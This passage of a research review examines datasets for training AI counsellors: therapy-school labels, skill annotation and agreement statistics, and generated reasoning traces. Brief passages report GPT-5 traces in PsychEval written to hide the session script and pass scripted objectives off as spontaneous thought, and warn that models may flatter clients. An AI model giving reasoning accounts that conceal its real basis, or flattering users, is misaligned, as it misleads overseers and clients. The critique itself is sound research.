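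These figures assume that the tester can use every case. A developer who trains on four-fifths of the cases will have only five or six integrative ones left for testing, which is too few for a useful success rate.

Counting sessions instead of cases doesn't solve the problem, because sessions with the same client tend to go well or badly together. Running each simulated client ten times doesn't solve it either, because this averages out the simulator's randomness but still covers only 28 clients. Having two AI counsellors see the same 28 clients is more promising, because the differences between clients then largely cancel out. Fewer cases can then be enough to show which counsellor is better, though each one's success rate remains as uncertain as before.

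### Whether the label matches the dialogue

The labels described so far may not match the dialogues. A label from a case report gives the therapy that the counsellor claimed to practise, and a label from a prompt gives the therapy that a developer asked for. Someone has to read the dialogue to find out whether the counsellor practises that therapy.

An example session published with HamRaz shows how a dialogue can differ from its person-centred label. Person-centred counsellors generally avoid giving direction, but the counsellor in this session suggests that a client who can't say no to people make a list of valued activities, celebrate each new boundary, try out some useful phrases and keep a journal. The advice is reasonable, but a CBT counsellor could have given it. One session is weak evidence about the other 3,399. But HamRaz's developers rated the dialogues themselves after failing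 to arrange an outside clinical review, and their relationship questionnaire covers empathy, acceptance and genuineness, so a counsellor could give plenty of advice and still score well.

Suhas and colleagues asked seven therapists to read two complete transcripts. Three judged the sessions "not appropriate" and four "somewhat appropriate". They were more positive about the simulated patient, whose account all seven found at least somewhat detailed. Suhas and colleagues conclude that the evaluation confirms the dataset's immediate usefulness. That seems generous, given the appropriateness ratings and that the therapists read only two of the 500 transcripts.

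The most thorough check was on KMI. Four certified Korean counsellors with experience of motivational interviewing rated 100 dialogues from KMI and 100 from AnnoMI on how well they followed the method's principles. KMI scored higher on every criterion, including resemblance to a real therapist, at 3.94 out of 5 against 3.72. The raters read AnnoMI in a machine translation, which they gave only 2.25 for fluency, and this probably explains why GPT-4 seemed more like a therapist than people demonstrating therapy did.

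Kim and colleagues also count reflections and questions, because a good motivational interviewer reflects more than they ask. In the standard manual, one reflection per question is fair and two is good. The ratio is 1.8 in KMI and averages 0.59 in MIDAS. By this measure, KMI's generated Korean dialogues would be better motivational interviewing than MIDAS's Spanish demonstrations.

KMI's count omits about 1,000 counsellor utterances, probably the question that opens each dialogue, and including them would lower its ratio to about 1.3. Gunal and colleagues had no ratings of their counsellors' proficiency and assumed that people demonstrating the method would do it well. They point out that 72 English sessions labelled high-quality have a similar average, 0.64. The manual's threshold may therefore be too strict for short demonstrations, or those sessions may be worse than labelled.

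Pan and colleagues spot-checked the accuracy of PsychEval's annotations but give no agreement figures. Their LLM judge's scores raise a further doubt about labels. The judge gave CACTUS, which is all CBT, 1.41 for CBT skill, and gave PsyDial 4.47, although PsyDial's counsellors mostly took a client-centred approach. Either the CBT label is a weak guide to what happens in CACTUS, or the judge is poor at recognising CBT.

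Researchers could test the labels blind by removing them from a few dozen sessions of each therapy and asking clinicians to identify the therapy. None of the checks above did this, though it would cost little more than the ratings that Kim and colleagues collected.

### Whether the school matters

Wrong labels would do less harm if the kind of therapy made little difference to clients, and there is a reasonable case that it does make little difference. Chen, Liu and colleagues cite research showing that effective treatment depends on the developing relationship between practitioner and client, which matters in every school. The inventory that Baldo and colleagues based their categories on has a group for "common factors", which different therapies share. By their counts, much of a CBT session consists of ordinary questions and reflections. On this view, a developer should collect examples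 of good listening and worry much less about which school they come from.

A counsellor can listen well and still leave out the treatment. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) gives the example of a model that skips imaginal exposure or calms the client too soon. Such a model would score well for empathy and fluency while removing the part of the therapy that is supposed to work. The therapists who read Suhas and colleagues' transcripts complained of repeated prompts such as "take a deep breath", which may be an example of calming the client too soon.

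How often a technique occurs is therefore a poor guide to its importance. A therapist may spend most of an exposure session on questions and reflections, but without the exposure the session would be a different treatment. This argument is strongest for therapies with an essential step, and weaker for person-centred therapy, where the relationship is most of the treatment.

Even a correct label doesn't show how skilfully the counsellor implemented the therapy, which Huang and colleagues call fidelity. Skill varies widely within a single school of therapy. *Estimating Quality in Therapeutic Conversations* (2025) uses 253 public sessions of motivational interviewing, of which 150 are high-quality and 103 low-quality. A developer who selected training data by therapy label alone would include all 253, so about two-fifths of the sessions would be low-quality.

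## Labels for the counsellor's skills

To leave out the weaker sessions, a developer has to know what each counsellor did and how well they did it. Researchers call this information "skill annotation", but they use the term for three different things.

### Label, rating and menu

A skill label names what one counsellor utterance does, such as reflecting or asking an open question. A competence rating scores how well the counsellor conducted a whole session. A skill menu is a list from which a language model picks a skill before writing the counsellor's next utterance.

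Labels and ratings both require someone to read a finished dialogue. Coders who use the MITI, the standard manual for motivational interviewing, produce both. *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how they give the session global scores and count behaviours such as reflections and questions. When a model chooses a skill from a menu before writing a reply, the choice is an instruction, and someone still has to check whether the model followed it.

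An utterance can be correctly labelled and still be a poor response. In her last session, Dana says that she nearly rang the counsellor about her sister's application. Suppose the counsellor had replied, "You were worried that you'd missed something." A trained annotator would correctly label this a reflection, but it is badly timed. Dana has just managed without reassurance, she has no more sessions, and the reply takes her back to the worry. It would have been sensible in the first session, because the counsellor was still finding out what she was afraid of.

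Counting reflections would give the counsellor equal credit in both sessions. The mistimed reflection could lower a competence rating, but a single score wouldn't show which utterance caused the problem.

### How to measure agreement

Before relying on skill labels, a developer should check whether different people would have chosen the same ones. The simplest measure is the percentage of utterances on which two annotators agree, but some of that agreement is luck. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

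kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators label each of 100 counsellor utterances as a reflection or not, and agree on 80. If each marks 50 as reflections, by chance they would both mark about 25 and both leave about 25 unmarked, agreeing on about 50. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 0.60. If each marks only 10, chance agreement rises to about 82, because both leave most utterances unmarked. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about −0.11.

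| | Each marks 50 | Each marks 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Both mark as a reflection | 40 | 0 |
| Only one marks as a reflection | 20 | 20 |
| Neither marks as a reflection | 40 | 80 |
| Observed agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.60 | −0.11 |

If two annotators each mark 10 of 100 utterances as reflections and have none in common, they still agree on the 80 utterances that both left blank. A reader who sees only "80 per cent agreement" would not know that they never agreed on a reflection.

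Some papers in this literature use Fleiss's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha, which both handle more than two annotators. Krippendorff's alpha can also give partial credit when annotators choose overlapping sets of labels. Like Cohen's kappa, both measures are 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 when agreement is no better than chance.

Agreement between annotators is typically around 0.6 for counselling skills. In *Schema-Guided Response Generation using Multi-Frame Dialogue State for Motivational Interviewing Systems* (2025), four annotators using 11 MITI categories reached a Fleiss's kappa of 0.60, and agreement between pairs of annotators ranged from 0.52 to 0.75.

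An overall agreement figure can hide large differences between skills. *Modeling Motivational Interviewing Strategies On An Online Peer-to-Peer Counseling Platform* (2022) reports alpha for each of 17 labels, on 14,797 utterances from the peer-support service 7 Cups. Annotators reached 0.95 for open questions and 0.87 for closed ones, but only 0.59 for reflections and 0.42 for persuading. A reader can usually recognise a question from its form, but has to work out the speaker's purpose to recognise persuasion.

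Some high agreement figures may not show that counsellors labelled the same statements in the same way. The three counsellors who labelled Gunal and colleagues' Spanish videos had an intraclass correlation of 92 per cent for reflections and questions on five trial conversations. This statistic usually compares totals, so two counsellors who each counted twelve reflections would match perfectly even if they had marked different ones.

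### AnnoMI and ESConv

*Anno-MI*, by Wu, Balloccu and colleagues, released the first freely accessible therapy dialogues with expert annotation. Professional therapists labelled the main thing each counsellor utterance does, according to *PhilHumans* (2024). The counsellor codes include simple and complex reflections, open and closed questions, information and advice. The therapists also labelled whether each client utterance leans towards changing the behaviour in question, against it or neither way.

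Many counsellor utterances do more than one thing. Dana's counsellor reflects and then asks an open question when she says, "That sounds exhausting. What do you think would happen if you read an email only once?" AnnoMI allows several labels on one utterance and marks one of them as the main behaviour. Kim and colleagues kept only the main label when they prepared AnnoMI to train the model behind their Korean dataset, so a reply like this would have kept only one of its two labels. They also used a classifier to add a label for affirming the client, so some of the labels their model learned from were machine-generated.

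AnnoMI also labels its sessions as high or low quality. *Consistent Client Simulation for Motivational Interviewing-based Counseling* (2025) explains that these labels come from each video's title and description, so they aren't ratings of competence. By this standard, 110 of the 133 sessions are high quality. The therapists who labelled the dialogues answered a survey afterwards, and *Creation, Analysis and Evaluation of AnnoMI, a Dataset of Expert-Annotated Counselling Dialogues* takes their answers to suggest that the sessions reflect good and bad practice in the real world. This is some reassurance, but people who film demonstrations of bad counselling presumably make the faults obvious.

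ESConv labels each supporter utterance with one of eight strategies: question, restatement or paraphrasing, reflection of feelings, self-disclosure, affirmation and reassurance, providing suggestions, information, and others. *TransESC* (2023) gives a short definition of each. *FiSMiness* (2025) describes the strategy as "the response rule selected for the current turn", so the label is closer to a statement of intent than to an outside reader's judgement. If a supporter chose "reflection of feelings" and then wrote something reassuring, the utterance would still be labelled as a reflection.

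*ESCoT* (2024) follows advice from experienced counsellors and adds six strategies from the textbook model of helping behind ESConv, including summarising, setting homework and immediacy (talking about what is happening between helper and client at that moment). It adds a skill only if a reader could easily identify it from a few sentences, a condition that any list of skills for labelling dialogue ought to meet.

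### What five psychologists could recognise

*Move by Move*, by Baldo and colleagues, is the most careful recent test of whether clinicians can recognise skills in a transcript. Its ten categories, or "moves", describe an utterance's purpose, so a question that tests a rigid belief counts as a challenge as well as a request for information. Five licensed US psychologists, each with more than six years of independent practice, labelled 868 counsellor utterances from 19 human transcripts. None had helped design the categories. They worked independently and could give an utterance several labels.

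The average alpha between pairs of psychologists was 0.63, and every pair scored between 0.59 and 0.66. No single annotator disagreed with the others unusually often, so the disagreement seems to come from the task. Alpha was lowest, at 0.19, for supporting change, which covers hope, readiness and the client's own reasons for changing.

The rarity of some labels explains only part of the pattern. The psychologists applied the label for explaining a condition or treatment 34 times in total, with agreement of 0.58. They applied the label for challenging a belief 66 times, but their agreement was only 0.34. Challenges seem harder to recognise, which is unfortunate for anyone building a CBT counsellor, because examining the client's beliefs is central to CBT.

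Baldo and colleagues then used the ten moves to compare clinicians with three language models: GLM 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT 5.6 Terra. In one experiment, each model read a real transcript up to some point and wrote the counsellor's next utterance. In another, each model conducted a whole session with a simulated client. A language-model classifier labelled the results. Its average alpha with the psychologists was 0.64, about the same as the psychologists' alpha with each other.

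With the real transcripts, all three models asked for information more often than the clinicians did, and sometimes kept asking after the client had said enough to move forward. The models rarely explained anything about the client's condition or treatment. Zhou and colleagues noticed the same shortage in the older models they tested for DiaCBT, so it is probably not limited to these three.

The most useful result is that the models would carry on a skills exercise, such as slow breathing, if a clinician had started it, but hardly ever began one themselves. They taught and practised skills within the session about as often as the clinicians when they continued real transcripts, but almost never when they led their own sessions. A fixed transcript test would have missed this weakness, because the clinician in the transcript had already decided whether to start an exercise.

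Baldo and colleagues also turned the ten moves into software tools, so that a model picked a move and then wrote the reply. This roughly halved the average gap between the models' mix of moves and the clinicians'. Putting the same descriptions of the moves in the prompt had little effect. Even with the tools, skill practice made up at most 2 per cent of the moves in sessions the models led.

These findings describe what the models do, and Baldo and colleagues do not call a more human mix of moves better counselling. The clinicians were speaking aloud and could see their clients, while the models had only text, which may account for some of the difference. Some of the human transcripts were also training demonstrations. But whatever the right mix is, a model that never starts an exercise will struggle to deliver a therapy that depends on exercises.

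### When annotators disagree

Researchers have to decide how to handle utterances on which the annotators disagree, and the decision can change the results. Baldo and colleagues let each model write up to four versions of a reply and checked whether any of them matched the clinician's move. With the tools, 63 per cent of replies matched when at least three of the five psychologists had to support a label. For the same replies, the figure was 73 per cent when one psychologist was enough.

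*GenAI for Social Work Field Education* (Sungarda, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a training tool for social workers. To build it, social work students labelled 4,734 counsellor utterances from 19 sessions in the Alexander Street collection, using a list of 20 skills, and experts then reviewed the labels with them. A skill counted if any one annotator had chosen it, which gave an average of 3.06 skills per utterance.

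Counsellors do combine skills, but the average of three per utterance is probably due partly to the labelling rule. If one student labelled an utterance active listening, another empathy and a third reflecting, the dataset would record three skills, even though the students may have meant the same thing. This does little harm in a tool that prompts trainees to try something new. It is more of a problem for an AI counsellor, which could learn to use three skills in every reply.

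### Ratings of whole sessions

Huang and colleagues' TherapyGym includes competence ratings by clinicians. Two licensed CBT practitioners scored 116 generated dialogues on the 11 items of the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, without knowing which model had played the therapist.

The practitioners agreed most on pacing (alpha 0.72) and homework (0.70), and least on guided discovery (0.23). A reader can see whether the counsellor set homework, but whether a question helped clients reach their own conclusion depends on what they said next and what they would have said anyway. For example, two competent raters could easily differ on how much Dana's counsellor achieved by asking, "What had you written down beforehand?"

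The dialogues may also have been too short to rate properly. Each has ten utterances, five from each side, which Huang and colleagues equate with 10 to 15 minutes of online therapy. A counsellor can hardly agree an agenda, examine a thought, ask for feedback and set homework in five utterances, so a low score for homework might be due more to the format than to the model.

Huang and colleagues report 993 expert ratings, but two people scoring 11 items for each of 116 dialogues would produce 2,552. Anyone using the ratings should therefore check what the published set contains.

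Huang and colleagues also tested their LLM judge on 133 clinician-led sessions already labelled as high or low quality, and it separated the two groups cleanly. The number of sessions and the labels match AnnoMI's. If these are the AnnoMI sessions, the test was easy, because the judge only had to tell videos presented as good counselling from videos presented as bad. Supervisors have to make a finer distinction, between an adequate session and a slightly better one.

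### A model as annotator

Human annotation is slow, so researchers have started to use language models instead. *Beyond Reflection* (Inaba, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to label all 306,495 counsellor utterances in KokoroChat, the Japanese role-play dataset. Each utterance got one of 11 tags, mostly adapted from ESConv and AnnoMI.

Two crowd workers labelled 318 of the utterances as a check. Their kappa with each other was 0.67, and the model's kappa was 0.71 with one worker and 0.69 with the other. The model evidently did about as well as the workers, but the sample is too small to show that it did better.

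This is good enough for comparing how often counsellors use common skills across thousands of sessions, but it is weaker evidence that any particular tag is right. The check covered about one utterance in a thousand, so it can have included only a few examples of each of the rarer tags. Crowd workers are also not counsellors. If they and the model both label "That must have been painful" a reflection because of its wording, they will agree whether or not the client was in pain.

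Inaba used the tags to examine which skills were more common in better sessions, as scored by the people playing the clients. Affirming (praising a client's efforts, strengths or actions) made up 9.9 per cent of counsellor utterances in the top-scoring third of sessions and 6.5 per cent in the bottom third. Questions were more common in the lower-scoring sessions, which fits Baldo and colleagues' impression that models probe too much. Gemini also estimated the client's distress, and more affirming was associated with a larger fall in distress during the session (a correlation of 0.20).

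The result doesn't show that affirming helps, because counsellors may praise clients more when a session is already going well. A model that Inaba trained on KokoroChat's scores also barely predicted how much people's emotions improved in ESConv (correlation 0.07). Ting and colleagues had found that affirming was the behaviour most typical of peer support, so a high rate of it is hardly a sign of professional skill.

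Inaba warns that an AI system which praises clients indiscriminately could end up flattering them. The paper calls for research on when counsellors should affirm, given what the client has just said, because counts of affirmations over a whole session don't include that context.

### PsychEval's 4,577 skills

Pan and colleagues' PsychEval divides what counsellors do much more finely than any other work, into 677 broad skills and 4,577 specific ones. GPT-5 extracted the broad skills from digitised textbooks, while the specific ones come from practical guides and transcripts. Each specific skill is listed under a broad one, with a note on when to use it and what the client might say to prompt it.

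Before each session, GPT-5 shortlists the 60 specific skills that best suit the session's goals. Before each counsellor utterance, the model picks one or two from the shortlist and writes them into the reasoning trace. If a skill still applies in the next utterance, the model has to select it again.

The list is very long for the amount of dialogue. PsychEval has 67,314 turns, so if each turn used one skill and the model used them all equally, each specific skill would come up about 15 times. The figure varies by therapy:

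| Therapy | Broad skills | Specific skills | Turns (approximate) | Turns per specific skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBT | 103 | 1,368 | 24,400 | 18 |
| Psychodynamic | 210 | 1,144 | 8,800 | 8 |
| Behavioural | 156 | 854 | 8,700 | 10 |
| Humanistic-existential | 136 | 752 | 9,700 | 13 |
| Postmodernist | 72 | 459 | 10,000 | 22 |

The integrative cases add about 5,600 turns and use skills from the other lists. Picking two skills per turn would at most double the figures.

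Actual use is bound to be much less even. In Sungarda and colleagues' data, the most common of 20 skills occurs 24 times as often as the rarest. Among thousands of skills, many probably appear only once or twice, and some perhaps never. A model can't learn when to use a skill from one example. The same skill may also appear under several therapies, since counsellors of every school are expected to listen. A developer would probably do better to train on the 677 broad skills, which average about 100 turns each.

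Some of the specific skills would be hard to find in a transcript. One of the published examples is "patiently listening to the client's narrative", which involves not interrupting and leaving the client room to talk. In PsychEval the counsellor and client take strict turns, so the counsellor cannot interrupt. Another example, in the instructions for choosing skills, translates roughly as "data-driven treatment monitoring and closed-loop management", which would be hard to recognise in a single reply.

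### Whether the chosen skill appears in the words

Pan and colleagues' instructions require the number and description of each chosen skill to match the shortlist. This ensures that the skill is on the shortlist, but not that the counsellor then uses it. They spot-checked the annotations but don't report how many labels they checked or how many were wrong, so the check doesn't show how often the counsellor uses the labelled skill.

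Many of the labels are probably right. GPT-5 follows instructions well, so if it selects "ask an open question", it will almost certainly ask one. Baldo and colleagues' experiment with tools also suggests that making a model commit to a skill before each reply, as PsychEval does, changes what it writes. The labels are doubtful for skills with no obvious form in words, such as listening patiently.

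DiaCBT gives a rough idea of how often a generator fails to show the intended strategy. Its reviewers checked each generated passage for this and discarded 27 per cent of the passages, some of them for being unrealistic or repetitive, so the share with the wrong strategy must have been lower. GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model than GPT-5, wrote that dialogue. PsychEval's error rate could well be only a few per cent, but outsiders can't tell from the published account.

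A short study could test whether counsellors can recognise the selected skill from the utterance alone. A researcher could remove the reasoning traces from 300 counsellor utterances and ask two counsellors per utterance to choose between the selected skill and three others from the same shortlist of 60. Guessing would be right a quarter of the time. If the counsellors did only slightly better than that, the label would describe little more than the model's plan.

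### Whether PsychEval is the only one

At least one open dataset other than PsychEval has skill labels, but a reader could easily conclude otherwise from Pan and colleagues' table comparing datasets, where only PsychEval has a tick in the column for skills. Their narrower claim, that PsychEval is the only open dataset to combine a reasoning trace for each turn, the stages of counselling and a hierarchy of skills, may well be true.

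The table leaves out AnnoMI, a public-domain dataset in which therapists labelled every counsellor utterance. AnnoMI's codes even form a small hierarchy, since they divide questions into open and closed and reflections into simple and complex. The table also leaves out ESConv, although Pan and colleagues include it in another table on size and write elsewhere in the paper that it "annotates emotional support strategies".

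PsychEval gives CACTUS a cross for skills, but the comparison table in DiaCBT gives both CACTUS and AnnoMI a tick for strategy labels. The two papers share five authors, so the disagreement over CACTUS is probably about what counts as a skill. If a skill has to belong to a hierarchy like PsychEval's, few other datasets could qualify.

DiaCBT is also missing from the table, but it is a weaker counterexample, partly because it may not be available to download. It has 14 strategies, including "Other", and gives each passage only one label. Judging by the dataset's total length, a generated passage averages about 11 utterances, so the counsellor may reflect, question and explain under a single label.

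The strategies are also closer to the parts of a CBT session than to conversational skills. They include setting the agenda, working with automatic thoughts and assigning homework, but not reflecting or asking an open question. A developer could use them to teach a model what comes next in a session, though not how to phrase it. The kappa of 0.685 in the DiaCBT paper measures how well three judges agreed when they compared AI counsellors, so it isn't evidence about the labels.

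| Dataset | What has a label or rating | Labels | Who chose them | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnnoMI | Each counsellor utterance | Reflections, questions, information, advice and others | Therapists | Public domain |
| ESConv | Each supporter utterance | 8 | Crowd workers | Public |
| KokoroChat tags | Each counsellor utterance | 11 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Public |
| *Move by Move* | Each counsellor utterance | 10, several allowed | Five psychologists | Real sessions licensed, generated ones promised |
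| Sungarda and colleagues' sessions | Each counsellor utterance | 20, several allowed | Social work students | Licensed transcripts |
| DiaCBT | Each passage | 14 | Psychology students for the sources, a language model with human review for the rest | No address in main text |
| TherapyGym | Each whole dialogue | 11 items scored 0 to 6 | Two CBT practitioners | Public |
| PsychEval | Each counsellor utterance, before the model writes it | 677 broad, 4,577 specific | GPT-5 | Public |

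For common skills such as reflecting and questioning, AnnoMI is the better choice because therapists read the dialogue before labelling it. Of the open datasets in the table, only PsychEval has labels for psychodynamic skills such as interpreting a dream or exploring a client's resistance, and a developer who needs examples of these would have to check the labels first.

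## The counsellor's reasoning

Even an accurate skill label leaves out why the counsellor chose that skill. In Dana's fourth session, she attributes her success with the two emails to luck, and her counsellor asks, "What had you written down beforehand?" The counsellor may suspect that Dana discounts good results and want to test this. The counsellor may also have lost her place and need a moment to think, or she may be following a CBT protocol in which the client always compares the prediction with the result.

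The transcript doesn't show why the counsellor set the task or what they would do next, which depends on the reason. Suppose Dana replied that she hadn't written anything down. A counsellor with a hypothesis would look for another way to test it, one following the protocol would probably set the task again, and one who was stalling would still need an idea.

*MIThinker* (2026) starts from this ambiguity. A language model takes each of 2,322 counsellor replies in AnnoMI and writes 20 lines of reasoning that could have led to it. This is a sensible way to avoid teaching a model that every reply has one explanation, but nobody knows which of the 20, if any, was the counsellor's.

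### Four records of reasoning

Researchers use the word "reasoning" for several kinds of record. One is the case formulation, which guides the counsellor over many sessions but rarely determines whether the counsellor should next ask a question or offer a reflection.

A supervisor's comments describe a session from the outside. For *CARE* (2026), two clinical supervisors searched Chinese counselling conversations for evidence to explain clients' scores on the Working Alliance Inventory. A good supervisor may notice things the counsellor missed, but has to guess what the counsellor intended.

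A counsellor's recollection is the only one of these records that comes from the person who did the reasoning. It is still imperfect, because people forget and may describe a lucky guess as if they had planned it.

Finally, a language model can write a reasoning trace before each utterance. The trace can influence the reply, but it does not record any counsellor's thoughts.

### PsychEval's trace

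The traces that Pan and colleagues had GPT-5 write make up nearly three-quarters of PsychEval's text, since a turn averages 93 words without the trace and 336 with it. They have four parts, which for Dana's fourth session might read:

1. **Assess the client.** The client sent both emails and nothing went wrong. She is giving luck the credit, so the result hasn't changed what she expects next time.
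2. **Track the relationship.** She told me about her doubts when she could have just reported a success. She seems comfortable disagreeing with me.
3. **Choose a skill.** Guided discovery: have the client compare her prediction with what happened.
4. **Set the tone and pace.** Ask one short question. Don't congratulate her yet, and give her time to remember.

Pan and colleagues describe the second part as monitoring the alliance, but in their published instructions the second field is for the client's emotional or mental state, such as anxious or avoidant. The instructions have no separate field for the relationship. Anyone studying how a counsellor repairs a strained relationship with a client should check how often the relationship comes up in the traces.

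A more serious problem is that the model must complete a given list of session objectives in order, rather than decide what to do. The instructions call it an "executor" and not a "decision-maker", and forbid it to reveal the list in the trace, so it has to present each objective as something the counsellor might have thought on the spot. If the next objective was to review Dana's written prediction, the trace above would leave out the main reason for the question.

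The same model also writes the client's side, with access to the client's full profile. It must write the counsellor as if she hadn't seen the profile, but a hunch in a trace may still be right because the model had access to the answer. These rules help produce a natural and orderly session, but they make the traces a poor record of how someone reaches a clinical judgement.

### Diagnosis, therapy and the client's beliefs

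*Beyond Empathy* (Hu, Si and colleagues, 2025) introduced PsyLLM, a model meant to do both diagnostic and therapeutic reasoning. Diagnostic reasoning means judging whether the client's symptoms fit a recognised disorder, and therapeutic reasoning means deciding what kind of help would suit the client.

The training data, OpenR1-Psy, has 19,302 dialogues. The client's side comes from 8,752 Reddit posts and two existing datasets, Psych8k and CPsyCounD. A DeepSeek model, which was instructed to use the diagnostic manuals DSM-5 and ICD-11 silently as background, wrote a reasoning trace and a reply for each client utterance. Another model then discarded dialogues in which the trace was incomplete, didn't match the reply or drew on no therapeutic or diagnostic framework. The traces are about three times as long as the replies.

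PsyLLM's reasoning seems to involve less diagnosis than this suggests. Its three sample traces mention CBT or humanistic therapy, but none names a disorder or works through diagnostic criteria. Two include a reminder to keep the reply under 150 words, a rule from the instructions used to generate the training data. PsyLLM has presumably learned to repeat the rule as part of its counselling reasoning.

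Five psychology graduate students gave PsyLLM's traces 96 per cent of the available marks. Hu and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is comparable to human expert standards, but the students had no expert's reasoning to compare it with. They judged whether the traces were clear, empathic and well justified, and a fluent rationalisation could also meet those criteria. Hu and colleagues are more cautious in their limitations section, where they write that the traces are not "verified clinical decision-making".

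Hu and colleagues also tested whether the guidance mattered. Leaving therapy out of the instructions for generating the data lowered the trained model's score from 0.778 to 0.697, and leaving out diagnosis lowered it to 0.740. But changing the instructions changes the replies as well as the traces. The experiment can't show that the reasoning helped without a comparison model trained on the same replies with the traces removed.

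The cognitive conceptualisation diagram in DiaCBT is closer to a case formulation. Besides core beliefs and the client's reactions to a situation, Zhou and colleagues include intermediate beliefs, which are the rules and assumptions that follow from the core beliefs. Dana's core belief might be that she is careless, and her rule might be that she is safe only if she checks everything. Before sending an email, she thinks it must contain a mistake, feels afraid and reads it ten times.

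A counsellor can test this account, and Dana can correct it. In DiaCBT, though, the diagram guides the model playing the client, so it helps explain what the client says. The counsellor's side has only a strategy label. If each trace had to name the belief or behaviour the counsellor was working on, a clinician could use the diagram to check whether it fitted the case.

### Making the reply follow the plan

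A model can also write a sensible plan and then fail to follow it. In *MOCC-R1*, Zheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens and trained a model to do it less.

The MOCC dataset contains 482 video sessions, about 203 hours, from YouTube and the Alexander Street collection. The 154 counsellors have verified credentials. Some of the 265 clients are real, and others are counsellors, graduate students or conference participants role-playing as clients. The Alexander Street recordings would be hard to share.

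The MOCC-R1 model writes a short account of the client's state, a general principle, a planned action and then the reply. Zheng and colleagues call this output consistent if the account fits the conversation and leads sensibly to the planned action, and the reply carries out that action.

Nobody had recorded the counsellors' reasons, so language models generated them. One model described the client's state without access to the counsellor's reply. It was then given the reply and inferred a principle and action that would explain it. Another model checked the result, and MOCC-R1 learned the format from the examples that passed.

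In the second stage of training, MOCC-R1 wrote several outputs for the same conversation and learned from their relative rewards:

reward = response quality × (0.5 + 0.5 × consistency)

A judge model rates each of the two conditions as full (1), substantial (0.6), weak (0.3) or none (0), and the lower rating becomes the consistency score. If a plan is fully sound but the reply barely carries it out, the score is 0.3 and the output keeps 65 per cent of its reward.

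MOCC-R1 produced inconsistent outputs in 12 per cent of cases, compared with 43 per cent for a model trained the same way without the consistency score. Most of the gain came from an increase in the share of replies that carried out the plan, from 60 to 89 per cent. These figures came from a judge model that was not used in training, so the gain was not merely a result of MOCC-R1 fitting its training judge. A clinical psychologist and two graduate students also compared the two models on 300 examples. They preferred MOCC-R1 for consistency in 76 per cent of comparisons and for helpfulness in 67 per cent.

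A reply can follow the model's plan and still be a poor choice. In one published example, a client goes out drinking more often than she plans to, but denies that alcohol causes problems at work or with friends. The real counsellor asked whether she had given up any important activities because of her drinking. MOCC-R1 generated a plan to reflect back the absence of social problems, and its reply did so, but the counsellor's question would probably have revealed more.

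### Expert comments on client resistance

Human explanations are available for one difficult part of counselling, responding to a client who resists. *Multi-dimensional Assessment and Explainable Feedback for Counselor Responses to Client Resistance* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses text conversations between real clients and licensed counsellors on Chinese platforms. Software picked out utterances in which the client seemed to resist, and the researchers paired each with the counsellor's next reply, giving 3,836 pairs.

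Annotators rated four qualities of each reply as absent, weak or strong: respect for the client's autonomy, alignment with the client's position, emotional resonance, and a useful direction for the conversation. They also explained their ratings in writing. In one example, a client blames their mother for how they feel, and the counsellor says, "Maybe it's just her way." The annotator explains that this defends the mother and sets the counsellor against the client.

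Two annotators rated each pair, and a third settled disagreements. Agreement was good, with a kappa of 0.74 to 0.77. The paper is unclear about who the annotators were. Its account of the data collection describes five licensed counsellors with more than ten years of practice each, but its introduction describes trained psychology students. Institutions must apply for the data and sign an agreement, and they would do well to ask who the annotators were.

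The ratings are also a reason not to treat real counselling as a model to copy. Only 7 per cent of the replies showed strong emotional resonance, and 41 per cent gave the conversation no useful direction.

These explanations are supervisors' comments, so they don't show why the counsellors replied as they did. The counsellor who defended the mother may have been trying to calm the client, or may have run out of ideas.

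### Whether traces teach clinical thinking

The best argument for training on traces is that an explanation contains information that a reply or a label leaves out. Li, Wang and colleagues trained one model on ratings alone and another on ratings and explanations. Adding the explanations raised F1 on the four qualities by 4 to 8 points on a 100-point scale. Some of this gain may be due to the learning rate, which was twice as high for the model trained with explanations. The models also only had to judge replies, which is easier than writing them, and people wrote the explanations.

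Zheng and colleagues' results are more relevant to generated traces, but less encouraging. They measured how closely each model's wording matched the real counsellor's next reply, on a scale from 0 to 100. A model trained only on replies scored 13.9. Adding traces without rewarding consistency gave 11.6, and the full method gave 14.2. The benefit over using no traces was small, although the comparison slightly disadvantages the models trained with traces, which had half as much data in the first stage of training. Matching wording is also a crude test, since several different replies could be equally good.

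The generated traces in PsychEval and OpenR1-Psy are plausible justifications that nobody has checked against a clinician's thinking, and Zheng and colleagues say that their annotations are not the counsellors' private reasoning. The traces can still be useful. A worked example in a textbook can teach a method even if the author never thought in those steps, and Baldo and colleagues found that models came closer to clinicians' habits when they chose a move before each reply. A supervisor can also use a trace to spot that a model has misread the client.

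The objection is much stronger when researchers use traces as a standard of clinical reasoning. A model that scores well for reproducing PsychEval's traces has shown that it can reason as GPT-5 does when instructed to hide its script.

Researchers could test this properly if they had counsellors' own reasons for their replies. In text counselling, a counsellor could type a one-line private note before each reply, perhaps with role-play clients at first because the notes would slow the conversation down. After a spoken session, she could watch the recording the same day and give her reasons for twenty of her utterances. A second clinician and a language model would then explain the same utterances without seeing her reasons. If the model's explanations matched hers about as often as the second clinician's did, the objection would be much weaker.

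A developer could test whether reasoning traces improve counselling by training copies of one model on the same replies with no traces, with generated traces, with the counsellors' notes, or with generated traces shuffled between replies. If the shuffled traces helped as much as the unshuffled ones, the benefit would not be due to clinical reasoning.

There appears to be no open dataset in which counsellors give their own reasons utterance by utterance.

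| Dataset | Record | Who wrote it | Amount | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsychEval | Trace before each counsellor utterance | GPT-5 | 67,314 turns | Public |
| OpenR1-Psy | Trace before each reply | DeepSeek | 19,302 dialogues | Public, non-commercial research |
| DiaCBT | Diagram of the client's beliefs | Language model | 108 cases | No address in main text |
| MOCC | Client's state, principle and planned action | Language model, partly from the reply | Half of the training examples | – |
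| *MIThinker*'s data | 20 possible reasons per reply | Language model, from the reply | 2,322 replies | – |
| Resistance dataset | Explanations of ratings | Counsellors or psychology students | 3,836 replies | On application |
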